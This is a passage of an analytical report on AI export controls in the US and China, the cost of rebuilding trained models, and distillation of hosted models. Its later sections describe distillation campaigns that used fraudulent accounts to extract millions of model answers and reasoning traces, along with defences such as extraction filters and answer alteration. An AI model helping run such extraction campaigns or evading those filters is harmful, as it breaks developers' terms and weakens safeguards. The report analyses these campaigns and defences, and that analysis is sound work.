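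The law professor Alan Rozenshtein has raised another theory, that a model's individual answers could be controlled technology. Just Security's *AI Model Outputs Demand the Attention of Export Control Agencies* argues that this follows from the existing definitions, which depend on what the information is, not on who or what produced it. The Law Reform Institute asked models from four American developers straightforward questions, and each model produced information in at least one category that would probably fall under the US rules on weapons technology. Nobody built anything from the answers, so the test does not show that they were correct.

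Under this theory, answers from a hosted model can export know-how, although about radar or missiles rather than training AI. Laboratories could also break the law internally if foreign employees got such answers from an unreleased model with fewer safeguards. But Lutnick's letter did not rely on particular answers, so the theory would not easily have justified the letter.

Mayer Brown found two further weaknesses. Under the regulations, technology must be required to develop, produce or use some other item, and the letter did not name one. Lutnick relied partly on a provision about military intelligence users in specific countries, but he restricted every foreign national, including citizens of close allies.

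Two Democratic and two Republican members of Congress asked in *Letter to Commerce Department on Frontier Model Export Controls* (Office of Rep. Liccardo, 2026) whether Commerce had consulted other agencies and given public notice, as the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 requires before officials identify an emerging technology for control. Jeffrey Kessler, who heads BIS, told a House committee in July that there had been no interagency review and that the law did not require one (S&P Global, 2026).

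The process requires officials to weigh how far other countries are developing the technology, how a control would affect American development, and whether it would limit the technology's spread, according to *AI Export Controls* (Cremean, 2025). The first and last factors are closely related to whether a rival could rebuild the capability anyway. Cremean, writing before the June order, concluded that many controls on AI software would be ineffective and that any new ones should be narrow.

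No court ruled on these arguments. Legion LegalTech, an American company whose employees in Canada had lost access to Fable, sued the government on June 23, asking a federal judge in Washington to cancel the order. The company argued that Commerce had exceeded its powers, and that Fable and its answers were "informational materials" that the government may not restrict under a related sanctions law. Legion's law firm confirms in Spencer Fane's *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360* that the case ended after Anthropic restored access. Commerce can therefore try the same approach again, and Cremean argues that courts generally uphold agencies' decisions on exports.

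### Voluntary review and remote access

The government also has a less formal way to restrict new models. President Trump's June 2 executive order created a voluntary framework that lets developers give the government up to 30 days to examine an advanced model before release. The order expressly rules out mandatory licensing. On June 26, however, OpenAI limited the launch of GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners at the government's request. By July 8, the company reportedly had approval for a full release.

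The Center for American Progress's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026) argues that companies can hardly refuse such requests after seeing what happened to Anthropic. The think tank is a political opponent of the administration, but the GPT-5.6 launch fits its description. The administration reportedly completed the framework in early August and declined to publish it, so outsiders can't check what the government is asking of developers. The publicly known details concern access to finished models, not the methods used to make them.

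The Remote Access Security Act, which was still pending in Congress at the end of June 2026, would let BIS regulate remote use of items that fall under its export rules. Mayer Brown reads the bill as a sign that BIS does not already have this power. The Act could settle whether BIS may restrict the use of a hosted model, but it would not by itself put training methods on the control list.

BIS has since restricted remote access to chips without waiting for the Act. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a rule that took effect on November 19 requires licences for advanced chips in data centres that provide "significant" computing power to companies based in China and certain other countries. Because the requirement applies to how a data centre uses its chips, BIS does not have to show that renting them out is an export. A Chinese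 developer that knows how to train a leading model but lacks the chips will find it harder to rent them abroad, though the rule does not restrict the developer's know-how.

### China's draft list

On October 16, 2026, China's commerce and science ministries published a draft revision of their catalogue of prohibited and restricted technology exports. It would add 40 technologies, 23 of them in AI. *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026), in the state-run Global Times, reports that the draft would ban exports of the core technologies of large models trained on important and sensitive national data. The ban would also cover AI agents that serve national defence, core government work or critical information systems.

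China Money Network's *China’s Proposal to Restrict Export of AI, Chip, and Solar Technologies* (2026) reports that the draft could restrict other models, meaning they would need permission, if they have at least two trillion parameters or certain leading capabilities. Moonshot's Kimi K3, with 2.8 trillion parameters, is above that threshold. The threshold is based on the size of the file, whereas the American one was based on the work that went into producing it. A developer who got the same performance from a smaller model could stay below the threshold, although the test for leading capabilities might still apply.

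The Chinese draft looks better suited to controlling know-how than the American rules because its catalogue lists technologies directly, while American officials usually have to connect a technology to a controlled item. Under Chinese regulations, exporting technology includes transferring technical secrets and providing technical services, so a company that helped a foreign partner train a model with a listed technology could need permission even if it never sent the weights. The scope would depend on how officials interpret phrases such as "core technologies", and the final catalogue could differ from the draft.

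The draft treats the use of hosted models in almost the opposite way to Lutnick's June order. According to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026), the controls would apply if a Chinese company deployed a restricted model overseas, but not if it kept the model in China and foreign customers used it through a website, an app or a programming interface.

The Chinese draft would exempt technology that is already public through papers or open-source releases, but new open-source exports would need a license through a simplified process. This licensing requirement could matter a great deal because Chinese companies publish many of the leading open-weight models. Moonshot, for example, might have to get permission before publishing a successor to Kimi K3, whereas US rules generally stop controlling a model's weights once they are published.

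EconoTimes' *China Drafts Controls on 23 AI Technologies, Separates Service Access* (2026) reports that the government has required companies to register some transfers in advance since October 16, even though its list is not yet final.

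## What does it cost to rebuild a model once the method is known?

A rival that knows how to train a model still has to pay for the final training run, some experiments of its own, data and staff. At the three companies with usable figures, final runs account for between a tenth and a quarter of spending on research compute. A rival with the complete method could therefore save most of the original cost in principle, but companies that follow the leaders still spend most of their research compute on work other than final runs. Waiting is a more dependable way to save, because the compute needed to reach a given capability falls severalfold each year, although estimates range from about twofold to sixtyfold.

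### What the rival has to pay for

The final training run is the easiest cost to estimate, because it is mostly the number of chips multiplied by the hours they run and the hourly rate per chip. Experiment costs cover training runs that don't produce a released model, such as the test models on Reflection's scaling ladder, failed runs and tests of ideas that were later dropped. Data costs include the people who write examples and the chips that generate artificial ones. The rest is spent on staff.

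Few companies publish these costs. Two Chinese developers, MiniMax and Z.ai, had to when they listed in Hong Kong in January 2026, and the research organisation Epoch AI extracted the figures. In the first nine months of 2025, MiniMax spent $142 million on research compute and $48 million on staff. In the first half of that year, Z.ai spent $183 million on research compute and $72 million on staff. For every dollar of research compute, MiniMax spent 34 cents on staff and Z.ai spent 39 cents, though the staff figures presumably include people who do no research.

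Data is harder to price because that breakdown doesn't list it separately. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* puts OpenAI and Anthropic's data-related spending, including on simulated environments where models practise tasks, in the billions of dollars.

### How much goes on the final run

Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, compared the two Chinese companies with OpenAI.

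| Company | Period of spending | Research compute | Share spent on final runs | Final runs in dollars |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 2024 | $5 billion | 9.6% | about $480 million |
| MiniMax | October 2024 to September 2025 | $141 million | 22.6% | about $32 million |
| Z.ai | July 2024 to June 2025 | $216 million | 12.3% | about $27 million |

The totals for MiniMax and Z.ai come from their share listings. For the final runs, Denain and Wu listed the models each company had released, allowing a quarter of a year between spending and release, and estimated how many operations each had taken to train. They turned operations into money with this formula:

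cost = operations ÷ (chip's peak speed per second × utilisation × 3,600) × price per chip-hour

Utilisation is the fraction of its peak speed that a chip achieves in practice. Chips with a peak of 989 trillion operations a second, running at 25 per cent utilisation, would take about 1.1 million chip-hours to train a model that needs 10^24 operations. At $2 per chip-hour, that would cost about $2.2 million. The researchers did not know the real utilisation and prices, so they repeated the calculation 50,000 times with values drawn from plausible ranges, such as $1.50 to $3 for the hourly price.

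The results are rough. MiniMax's share depends heavily on one video model, Hailuo 02, whose final run cost an estimated $5 million to $51 million (90 per cent interval), so it could account for 4 to 36 per cent of the company's research compute. Without the Hailuo models, MiniMax's share falls to 12.2 per cent (interval 6.4 to 23.5 per cent). That figure is a little too low, because the total still includes the research behind Hailuo. Z.ai's share is probably too high, because its total includes rented computing but not hardware it owns.

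The figure for OpenAI has the weakest source. Epoch AI took it from press reports about documents that OpenAI had shown investors in September 2024, so the last quarter of the year was a forecast. For GPT-4.5, one of the main models in the calculation, Epoch AI assumed 40,000 to 100,000 chips running for 90 to 165 days. The run cost about $130 million if every assumption is at its low end and about $1.2 billion if every one is at its high end. Neither extreme is likely, but 9.6 per cent is less exact than it looks. The figure is also old. OpenAI has committed to about $50 billion of compute for 2026, counting all uses, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer*.

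Two smaller developers kept detailed logs, which are better evidence than financial estimates. *The Hidden Cost of Thinking* (Morrison, Smith and Strubell, 2026) reports that developing Olmo 3, a family of open models from the Allen Institute for AI, took 8.34 million chip-hours. Final runs took 17.8 per cent of that, and experiments and failures took the rest. Experiments took 68.5 per cent of the compute in pre-training, 97.5 per cent in mid-training, when the team tried out mixtures of selected data, and 91 to 93 per cent in reinforcement learning. For an earlier generation of models, experiments and failures took only about 50 per cent of the total. Morrison and colleagues attribute the rise to the extra stages, each with its own settings to work out.

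Kyutai, a French laboratory, used an even smaller share of its project's compute on the final runs when it built a speech model called Moshi from scratch. *Environmental Footprint of GenAI Research* (López-Rauhut, Landrieu and colleagues, 2026) puts that share at less than 4 per cent. Design and tuning took 71 per cent, and debugging and failed runs took almost 14 per cent. In all, 1,472 training runs failed.

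### How much of the rest could a rival skip?

If the final run is a tenth of the total cost, a rival that knows which experiments worked might hope to pay only that tenth. Kyutai's logs are the most direct test of this idea because they cover both new and familiar work by the same team. Kyutai used about 6.5 times as much compute in total as in the final run for its text model, which had a fairly standard design, and about 40 times as much for its main speech model, which was new.

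Kyutai also built a variant of the speech model to turn written conversations into spoken training data. The team had used about 110 chip-hours in total for every chip-hour of the final run when post-training the main model, but only about nine for the variant. Knowing the method therefore cut the overhead by a factor of more than ten. Because the same people did this work with their own code, a rival might see a similar reduction if it hired the whole team, but probably a smaller one if it had only read a paper.

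The three companies' accounts don't show such a clear effect. If knowledge from the leaders let followers skip many experiments, the followers should spend a larger share on final runs. MiniMax does, but mainly because of Hailuo. Z.ai's 12.3 per cent is hardly different from OpenAI's 9.6 per cent, given the margins of error. Denain and Wu conclude that three companies are too few to settle the question. MiniMax may also have avoided some experiments by training on the answers of Anthropic's Claude models.

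Data from more companies would not entirely solve the problem. A developer that avoids repeating other people's experiments can spend the savings on new ones, and its accounts will look the same as before. MiniMax and Z.ai are trying to build competitive products, so their spending doesn't show the minimum they would need to reproduce a particular model. Research spending also includes work that a copier could skip, such as developing models for later release, and work it might have to repeat, such as generating synthetic data.

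Case studies suggest that copying can be quick. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) describes a small academic team that came close to reproducing AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's program for predicting protein structures, within seven months of its release and with limited public information. Several companies followed OpenAI's first reasoning model, o1, with their own within months. Epoch AI still doubts that copying methods can make up for having a tenth of the leaders' compute. The leaders can copy too, and a follower that learned everything on release day would still need perhaps three months for its training run. These are good reasons to think a follower will stay behind, but they matter less if it only wants what the leaders could do a year ago.

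### GPT-2, withheld and rebuilt

In February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a language model with 1.5 billion parameters. It published a paper but withheld the full model's weights, citing the risk that people would use it to mass-produce deceptive text. Over the following months it released progressively larger versions.

Connor Leahy, then a student in Munich, soon tried to rebuild the largest GPT-2. He followed the paper as closely as he could and trained for about a week on Google chips more powerful than OpenAI's. His *Addendum* compares the two models by perplexity, which is roughly the number of equally likely words a model is choosing between at each step, so lower is better. On a standard set of Wikipedia text, OpenAI's model scored 18.67 and Leahy's 43.79. On another test the scores were 8.63 and 109.47. Leahy blamed his training setup and settings, and doubted that his model wrote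 even as well as the smallest GPT-2, which had 117 million parameters. He decided not to release it.

In August two master's students at Brown University succeeded in replicating GPT-2. Gokaslan, Cohen and colleagues report in *OpenGPT-2* that neither student had worked on language models before, and that training cost about $50,000 in cloud computing, which Google provided. OpenAI's paper said little about how it had cleaned its data, and the team tried to contact the researchers without success. The students therefore collected web pages that Reddit users had linked to and approved, removed near-duplicates and discarded very short documents. Their model's perplexity was close to GPT-2's on most of the datasets they tried.

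One important difference was that the Brown students adapted the code of Grover, a similar model that other researchers had already trained, instead of working from the paper alone. Most of Grover's settings worked without much change. Leahy had enough hardware and a description of the design, but he seems to have lacked settings already tested at that size. Two attempts are too few to prove that this explains the gap, especially as Leahy also made mistakes in his evaluation. Still, much of what OpenAI's paper left out was available from another team, and OpenAI could not have kept it secret. OpenAI released the full weights in November 2019, nine months after the announcement.

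The cost of matching GPT-2 has since fallen by more than 99%. Willison (2026) quotes Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI, who calculated that the original training run used 32 chips for a week and cost about $43,000. In January 2026 Karpathy beat GPT-2's combined score on a set of 22 tests after about three hours on one machine with eight Nvidia chips, for about $73. By March, contributors to the project had cut the time to about two hours, and the largest saving came from changing the dataset.

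The fall from $43,000 to $73 is nearly 600-fold over seven years, or about 2.5-fold a year. *Beating GPT-2 for <<$100*, Karpathy's account of the work, credits better chips, software, algorithms and data. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026) finds that AI chips have delivered 49 per cent more performance per dollar each year since 2023. If that rate had held since 2019, chips would account for roughly a factor of 16, and know-how for the remaining factor of about 36, or about 1.7-fold a year.

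### DeepSeek's $5.6 million

The best-known figure for the cost of training a modern model is the $5.6 million that DeepSeek reported for V3 in December 2024. DeepSeek multiplied 2.788 million chip-hours by an assumed rental price of $2 per chip-hour. That much computation takes about eight weeks on the company's cluster of 2,048 chips.

DeepSeek's figure for V3 covers only the final training run, from pre-training to post-training. DeepSeek said it excludes earlier research and experiments on the design, algorithms and data. The figure also excludes salaries and the further training that turned V3 into the reasoning model R1. If V3's final run took the same share of research compute as final runs did at OpenAI, MiniMax and Z.ai, DeepSeek spent between $25 million and $58 million on research compute for V3. This is a rough guess because those shares cover all of a company's models over a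 year.

The $5.6 million figure is a poor estimate of what V3 cost DeepSeek, but a much better estimate of what it would have cost a rival that already had DeepSeek's code, data, settings and engineers. Nor is the figure inexplicably low. Epoch AI estimates that R1 took about 4 × 10^24 operations, guesses that o1 took ten times as many, and thinks many claims about R1's low cost are overstated.

### Does know-how or compute explain the differences?

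In *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026) tried to measure the value of know-how using the MMLU-Pro scores of 809 language models released between October 2022 and March 2025. MMLU-Pro is a multiple-choice test on academic and professional subjects.

Their method was a regression, which splits each model's score into parts. One part depends on the compute that went into training. Another depends on the release date and captures progress that the whole field shared. There is also a part for each developer, which the researchers call the "secret sauce", and whatever remains belongs to the individual model:

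log-odds of the score = constant + 0.79 × log₁₀(compute) + period + developer + remainder

The log-odds are the logarithm of the ratio of right to wrong answers, after a correction for guessing. Ten times the compute raises them by 0.79, so the other parts can be expressed as multiples of compute. Microsoft's developer effect was 1.41, and 10^(1.41/0.79) is about 61, so its models scored as well as those of a typical small developer with 61 times the compute. DeepSeek's multiple was 2.3. Progress shared across the field over the period had the same effect as 7.5 times the compute.

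Differences within companies were almost as large. After allowing for compute, date and developer, a model at the 90th percentile used its compute 41 times as efficiently as one at the 10th. Some of that gap must come from models built for different purposes, but the gap still suggests that a company's general know-how does not guarantee an efficient model. A thief would probably gain more from the recipe for the company's best model than from a description of its usual methods.

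Compute explained about 80 to 90 per cent of the performance of the best models, and it grew about 5,000-fold between the best early model and the best late one. But Mertens and colleagues also looked for the smallest model from a major developer that could reach a fixed score of 15 per cent on the test, corrected for guessing. The compute required fell about 50-fold, and shared progress and company know-how contributed about equally to the saving. When they included small developers, the compute required fell about 8,000-fold.

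Rebuilding an ageing restricted model means reaching a fixed score while methods keep improving, so know-how greatly reduces the compute required. A company trying to overtake the leaders, however, needs more compute almost regardless of what it knows. A secret method may therefore matter most to a rival that is short of chips and will accept last year's capability.

That conclusion goes somewhat beyond the evidence, because 15 per cent is a low score. Models had passed it by January 2023, and nobody would restrict a model for reaching it. The compute needed to match a leading model may fall more slowly. Results also vary by subject. The spread within companies rose from 41-fold to 186-fold on a set of hard mathematics problems.

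The study leaves out reasoning models, which now lead the field, because its data did not capture the compute they use while answering. It counts only the compute used in training runs, so a company with an efficient recipe looks efficient even if it used ten times as much compute on experiments to find that recipe. When a developer trains a small model on the output of a large one, the study also doesn't count the large model's compute toward the small one. Microsoft's small Phi models, for example, learned largely from model-generated text. Some of the "secret sauce" may therefore be compute that somebody used on another model.

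For closed models, even the size of the final training run is uncertain. The study uses an outside estimate of about 4 × 10^27 operations for GPT-4.5. Epoch AI's highest assumptions for the same run, 100,000 chips for 165 days, would allow only about 1.4 × 10^27, even with every chip at peak speed throughout. If the true number was a tenth of the study's estimate and the rest of the equation stayed fixed, compute contributed about 2.1 to the rise in log-odds instead of 2.9, which is still twice what shared progress and company know-how contributed together. Mertens and colleagues also repeated the analysis without the outside estimates for closed models, and compute remained the main cause of progress at the top. The main result therefore looks sound, although the exact percentages look unreliable.

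### How fast the price of a fixed capability falls

RAND cites an estimate, based on models released up to 2023, that the required compute halves every eight months. Several later estimates show a faster decline. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), which places many tests on a common scale, estimates a fourfold to eightfold reduction a year in the comparisons that use Meta's Llama models. *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which campaigns for strict limits on advanced AI. It tracks the least compute used to reach each level of capability over time. The weighted average of its estimates is a sixtyfold reduction a year, and the median across levels is sixteenfold.

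After reviewing these and other estimates, Epoch AI's best guess in February 2026 was tenfold a year, with an 80 per cent chance that the true rate lies between twofold and fiftyfold. The range is wide because developers rarely disclose their compute, only a few models reach any given level, and companies tune models to do well on popular tests. Several estimates agree on about three- or fourfold a year, but *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026) points out that they measure different things.

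If the compute needed falls threefold a year, a capability that takes 10^26 operations today would take 10^25 in about 25 months. At sixtyfold a year, the same drop would take about seven months. *The Closing Window* (2026) warns that such falls would eventually let developers train dangerous models on small clusters that no regulator monitors.

Researchers also disagree about whether developers with little compute benefit as much from better methods as those with a lot. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, trained small models with and without some of the main inventions of the past decade. Most of the inventions saved little compute, and together they reduced the compute needed by less than a factor of ten. The exception was the switch from LSTMs, an older kind of network that reads text one token at a time, to transformers. The transformer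 needed about an eighth of the LSTM's compute to reach a modest level of accuracy and about a twenty-ninth to reach a higher level, so its advantage grew with scale.

Gundlach and colleagues extended these trends to the compute budgets of 2023 and estimated a total saving of 3,360-fold since 2012, or about 2.1-fold a year. The switch to transformers accounted for a factor of 352, better rules for dividing compute between a larger network and more data for 3.7, and everything else for 2.6. The first two changes, whose value grows with compute, account for 88 per cent of the total on a logarithmic scale.

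This matters for rebuilding because leading developers already use both changes. Anyone who retrains a 2026 model starts with a transformer, so they can't gain by switching to one. The same series of new models can show rapid progress compared with LSTMs and none compared with ordinary transformers. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) models an extreme version of this idea, in which better algorithms raise capability only while there is enough compute to exploit them, so capability eventually stagnates if compute stops growing.

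Today's models may still become cheaper to rebuild. The experiments were tiny, and Epoch AI notes that the trends had to be extrapolated across about five orders of magnitude to reach modern budgets. The experiments also left out improvements in data, which may be the larger part of recent progress. *Pretraining progress is mostly data* (Patel and Han, 2026) compared model designs and datasets from 2019 to 2025 in small-scale tests. Its oldest dataset was the one the Brown students had assembled to rebuild GPT-2. On what the paper calls a naive reading, better data explains most of the progress between 2019 and 2024. If that is right, a rebuilder gains a lot whenever someone publishes a better dataset, even without a new kind of network.

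### One example worked through

Suppose a developer spends $1 billion on research compute to produce one model, and the final run takes 10 per cent of that, or $100 million, which is close to OpenAI's share. Staff cost another 35 cents per dollar of research compute, or $350 million, about the same ratio as at MiniMax and Z.ai. Data costs $150 million, a figure invented for this example.

Two rivals want to match the model. The well-informed rival has the full recipe, including the code, the settings and a record of what failed. This example assumes that its experiments need only as much compute as the final run, which brings its total to twice the final run. That assumption is another invented figure. The ordinary rival knows the field's standard methods and uses 6.5 times the compute of the final run in total, as Kyutai's text model did. Both can rent chips at the market price, pay for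 staff in the same proportion as the developer, and buy their own data.

| Cost in millions of dollars | Original developer | Well-informed rival | Ordinary rival |
|---|---|---|---|
| Final run | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Experiments | 900 | 100 | 550 |
| Staff | 350 | 70 | 230 |
| Data | 150 | 150 | 150 |
| **Total now** | **1,500** | **420** | **1,030** |
| **Total if the rival starts in two years** | | **230** | **about 410** |

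The recipe saves the well-informed rival 72 per cent of the developer's costs, while general knowledge saves the ordinary rival only about 31 per cent. Almost all of the difference comes from the cost of the experiments each still has to run, which is the figure with the least evidence behind it.

The last row assumes that the compute needed for this capability falls threefold each year and that chips deliver 49 per cent more compute per dollar each year. Over two years, that divides the cost of compute by 3² × 1.49², or about 20. The calculation applies this reduction to experiments and final runs, and holds staff and data costs constant.

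After two years the well-informed rival's compute costs only $10 million, so the disputed rate of progress hardly affects its total. Compute would cost about $20 million if progress were 2.1-fold a year and less than $1 million if it were tenfold, but staff and data would cost $220 million either way. If the rival had stolen the data too, its total would be about $80 million. The assumption that data stays expensive therefore deserves the most suspicion, since better public datasets could lower the total in the same way for a rival that had stolen nothing.

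A rival that cannot buy newer chips gets only part of this saving. At $2 per chip per hour, the original $100 million final run would occupy about 23,000 of today's chips for 90 days. Two years of threefold annual progress would cut that to about 2,600 of the same chips. That is still more than DeepSeek used for V3, but far easier to assemble under export controls.

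## How much can be copied from a model's answers?

Without having a model's weights, a company can still copy some of its skills through distillation, which means paying for the model's answers and training another model on them. The answers can replace some of the data and expert work that training requires, but the company still needs its own base model, chips and engineers. In 2026 Anthropic, OpenAI and Google accused Chinese companies of distilling their models. Experts disagree about how much those companies gained, and there is little published evidence on the question.

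### How answers become training data

In distillation, one model, called the student, learns from the answers of another, called the teacher. Google researchers developed the technique in 2015 for image and speech recognition, according to Toner. In its original form, the student learns from the probability the teacher gives to each possible answer. For a photograph, the teacher might give 70 per cent to "wolf", 29 per cent to "husky" and almost nothing to "bus". By training to match these probabilities, the student learns that wolves look like huskies, which it would not learn from the label "wolf" alone.

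A customer of a hosted language model normally receives only text, so developers who want to copy from one now usually collect its answers and use them as worked examples in another model's post-training. AsiaOne's *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026), a Reuters investigation, describes a 2024 project at Shanghai Jiao Tong University. The researchers selected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1, translated them with a smaller OpenAI model, and assembled 10,750 examples in two languages, which they used to train Alibaba's Qwen2.5-72B further. A former Alibaba engineer said this approach appeals to teams short of chips because they pay for a difficult answer once and can keep using it.

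A teacher model can also judge the student's attempts during reinforcement learning. A program can check a sum, but judging a legal memo takes an expert or a capable model. According to Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), DeepSeek had Claude grade answers against lists of criteria. A teacher can also write the tasks, tens of thousands at a time.

Toner told the Senate committee that distillation can speed up or replace some phases of development but cannot be used to steal a whole model. The Shanghai team, for example, started with a 72-billion-parameter model that Alibaba had already trained.

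Much distillation is routine. Google makes its cheaper Gemini Flash models by distilling its larger ones, and academics distil commercial models for research. The dispute is about companies that use another company's model to build a rival product. OpenAI's terms restrict this, with some exceptions, and Anthropic's forbid it without permission. AsiaOne notes that distillation itself is not illegal, so the clearest complaint against such a company is that it broke a contract. Toner thinks that recreating a competitor's training data this way could also count as misappropriating trade secrets.

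### What the American companies reported

On February 23, 2026, Anthropic, which does not sell Claude in China, accused three Chinese companies of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. Anthropic said it had traced the campaigns with high confidence, partly by matching technical records to the public profiles of senior staff at Moonshot, one of the three companies.

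| Company | Exchanges with Claude | What it was after |
|---|---|---|
| MiniMax | over 13 million | Coding by AI agents, use of software tools |
| Moonshot | over 3.4 million | Reasoning, tool use, coding, data analysis, operating a computer, vision |
| DeepSeek | over 150,000 | Reasoning, grading, inoffensive answers to politically sensitive questions |

Anthropic detected MiniMax's distillation campaign before MiniMax had released the model it was training. When Anthropic launched a new Claude model during the campaign, MiniMax moved nearly half its traffic to the new model within 24 hours. A distiller can therefore start learning from a new model almost as soon as it is released.

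These campaigns were small compared with pre-training. If each exchange produced 2,000 tokens (an invented figure), 16 million exchanges would produce 32 billion tokens, about 0.2 per cent of the 13.7 trillion that Reflection collected for Beam. At an illustrative price of $15 per million tokens, those tokens would cost about $480,000, whereas MiniMax spent $141 million on research compute in the year to September 2025.

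OpenAI made similar accusations in a letter to a House committee, as did Google in a report on security threats. Toner calls Anthropic's account the most detailed of the three, and says all three companies judged that the Chinese firms had broken their terms of service.

The reported numbers then grew. In June, Anthropic accused operators linked to Alibaba of extracting 28 million responses (Ofonagoro, 2026, *Anthropic Accuses Alibaba of Extracting 28M Claude Responses*). In September, it attributed to Alibaba more than 151 million exchanges between May and July (The Jerusalem Post, *Anthropic disrupts Russian, Chinese AI campaigns targeting its Claude models*). That is about nine times the February total for all three companies, though some of the increase may reflect better detection.

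DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax had not responded publicly when TechInformed covered the February accusations. Alibaba had not replied to the Global Times when the newspaper published Chen and Zhang (2026), *Anthropic's 'distillation' claims against Chinese firm lack substance*. The article quotes Tian Feng, a former dean of the Intelligence Industry Research Institute at the Chinese AI company SenseTime, who called the accusations an attempt to "kick away the ladder" and said the whole industry uses distillation. The industry does use distillation, but that does not answer the charge that Alibaba used fraudulent accounts.

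### How much did the answers help?

Toner testified in April that distillation probably helps Chinese developers somewhat but is unlikely to be the main reason they keep up. Toner considered several other factors at least as important, including the developers' own innovations and other kinds of theft.

Three US agencies, the NSA, CISA and FBI, went much further in September. In a joint cybersecurity advisory on "industrial-scale distillation campaigns" (2026), they accused DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai of extracting billions of tokens, probably with the Chinese government's knowledge. They called distillation the "critical core" of these companies' model development. A US official likewise told Reuters that Washington sees distillation as the main reason the gap has narrowed, according to AsiaOne. Two people familiar with the Chinese developers disagreed and also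 credited advances in engineering, algorithms, data and model design.

The agencies based their conclusion on the scale and sophistication of the campaigns, but scale shows how much data the companies collected, not how much their models improved. The advisory also lists GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 among the models that DeepSeek distilled between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train R1 and V3. GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 came out after mid-2025, so they could have contributed only to later versions of DeepSeek's models. The agencies may have stronger evidence that they cannot publish.

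Anthropic also argues that Chinese advances depend "in significant part" on distillation. It can see the traffic on its own service better than anyone, but it competes with these companies and supports tighter export controls on them. EconoTimes' *U.S. Agencies Accuse Six Chinese AI Firms of Model Distillation* (2026) notes that neither Anthropic's figures nor the agencies' advisory measures how much distillation contributes to China's AI industry as a whole.

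Indirect signs are weak too. MiniMax's high share of spending on final runs may be due to its video models rather than Claude's answers. Denain and Wu also mention a finding that Z.ai's GLM-5 often identifies itself as Claude, but they give this little weight because the model could have learned this from AI-written text on the web.

Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, and Anthropic considers this reasoning more valuable to distillers than the answers. *Anthropic公布反蒸馏进展* (许, 2026) describes an experiment, published by Anthropic, that trained one student model on the full reasoning of Claude Opus 4.8 and another on summaries of it. On SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real software problems, the student trained on full reasoning solved 80.4 per cent and the one trained on summaries solved 71.8 per cent, a difference of 43 problems.

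The experiment suggests that a company can make distillation less useful by hiding the full reasoning. The total gain from distillation can't be determined from the reported results, because they include no score for the same student without any of Claude's data. The summaries added almost nothing if the student could already solve 70 per cent of the problems, but they helped a great deal if it could solve only 40 per cent.

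Z.ai's releases in late 2026 offer a rough test of what happens when distillation gets harder. The company planned to release GLM-5.5, a model with about 3 trillion parameters, in November but missed the date. A person familiar with the matter told Reuters that better safeguards against distillation were part of the reason, according to The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026). But Z.ai released GLM-5.4 that same month, building it on an existing model with 750 billion parameters. The company says a new design lets GLM-5.4 match models with two to three trillion.

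If both accounts are right, Z.ai relied on distillation enough that losing it caused a delay, but the company could also make progress in other ways. That fits Toner's view better than the agencies', although one anonymous source and one company's claim about its own product are thin evidence.

### What security for the weights leaves open

Even if a developer keeps a model's weights perfectly secure, a rival can copy some of the model's abilities from the answers it buys. Just Security makes the similar point about weapons technology that the risk from a model's outputs remains however its weights are restricted. The AI Diffusion Rule's licence requirement for weights would not by itself have stopped a company from selling answers abroad.

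A distiller still gets much less than a thief who takes the file, because it can copy only the skills that it asks about and that the model's answers demonstrate. The thief gets everything the model can do, including whatever the developer's filters block. Filters on dangerous requests should therefore limit what leaks, but they do not always work. Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026) accuses Z.ai, also known as Zhipu, of distilling leading American models' skills in cyberattack and defence. Anthropic also warns that companies have released distilled models without comparably strong safeguards.

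The number of people who can use a model also matters. A distiller has fewer opportunities to copy Mythos, which Anthropic offers only to selected organisations, than a model on general sale. According to the agencies' advisory, Moonshot trained Kimi K3 on a significant amount of data from Claude Fable 5, which the June order had briefly closed to foreigners.

Distillation is probably best understood as a way to speed up a rebuild, since it cannot replace one. Suppose a rival would need two years to rebuild a model alone, or 18 months using the model's answers. Perfect security for the weights would prevent their theft, but the rival would still save those six months. Only limiting the model's use or making its answers less useful for training could prevent that.

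### Defences and their costs

Anthropic reported in October that new defences had cut the amount of data distillers collect by around 90 to 99 per cent. According to Deccan Chronicle's *Anthropic Says New Safeguards Sharply Reduce AI Distillation Attacks* (2026), the figure refers to tokens of Claude's reasoning. It presumably excludes any distillation that Anthropic failed to detect. The benefit to distillers may also have fallen by less than the amount of data. One per cent of the 16 million exchanges reported in February would still be 160,000, about fifteen times as many examples as the Shanghai team used.

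According to 许, Anthropic restricts access to Claude's reasoning, uses filters to block attempts to extract it, and makes repeated attempts harder and more expensive by tightening usage limits and charging for blocked requests. It has also closed tens of thousands of accounts.

Defenses against copying also affect legitimate customers. Some developers have had to rewrite software that uses Claude. The filters wrongly block fewer than one request in a thousand, but a business that sends a million requests a day could still lose hundreds of them daily. Since September 24, customers have had to pay for these blocked requests. Anthropic had already tightened identity checks for educational accounts, security researchers and start-ups in February.

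As another defence, the NSA, CISA and FBI recommend subtly altering the answers sent to suspected distillers. This could be harder on innocent customers than blocking their requests, because they would notice a block but might get worse answers without knowing it.

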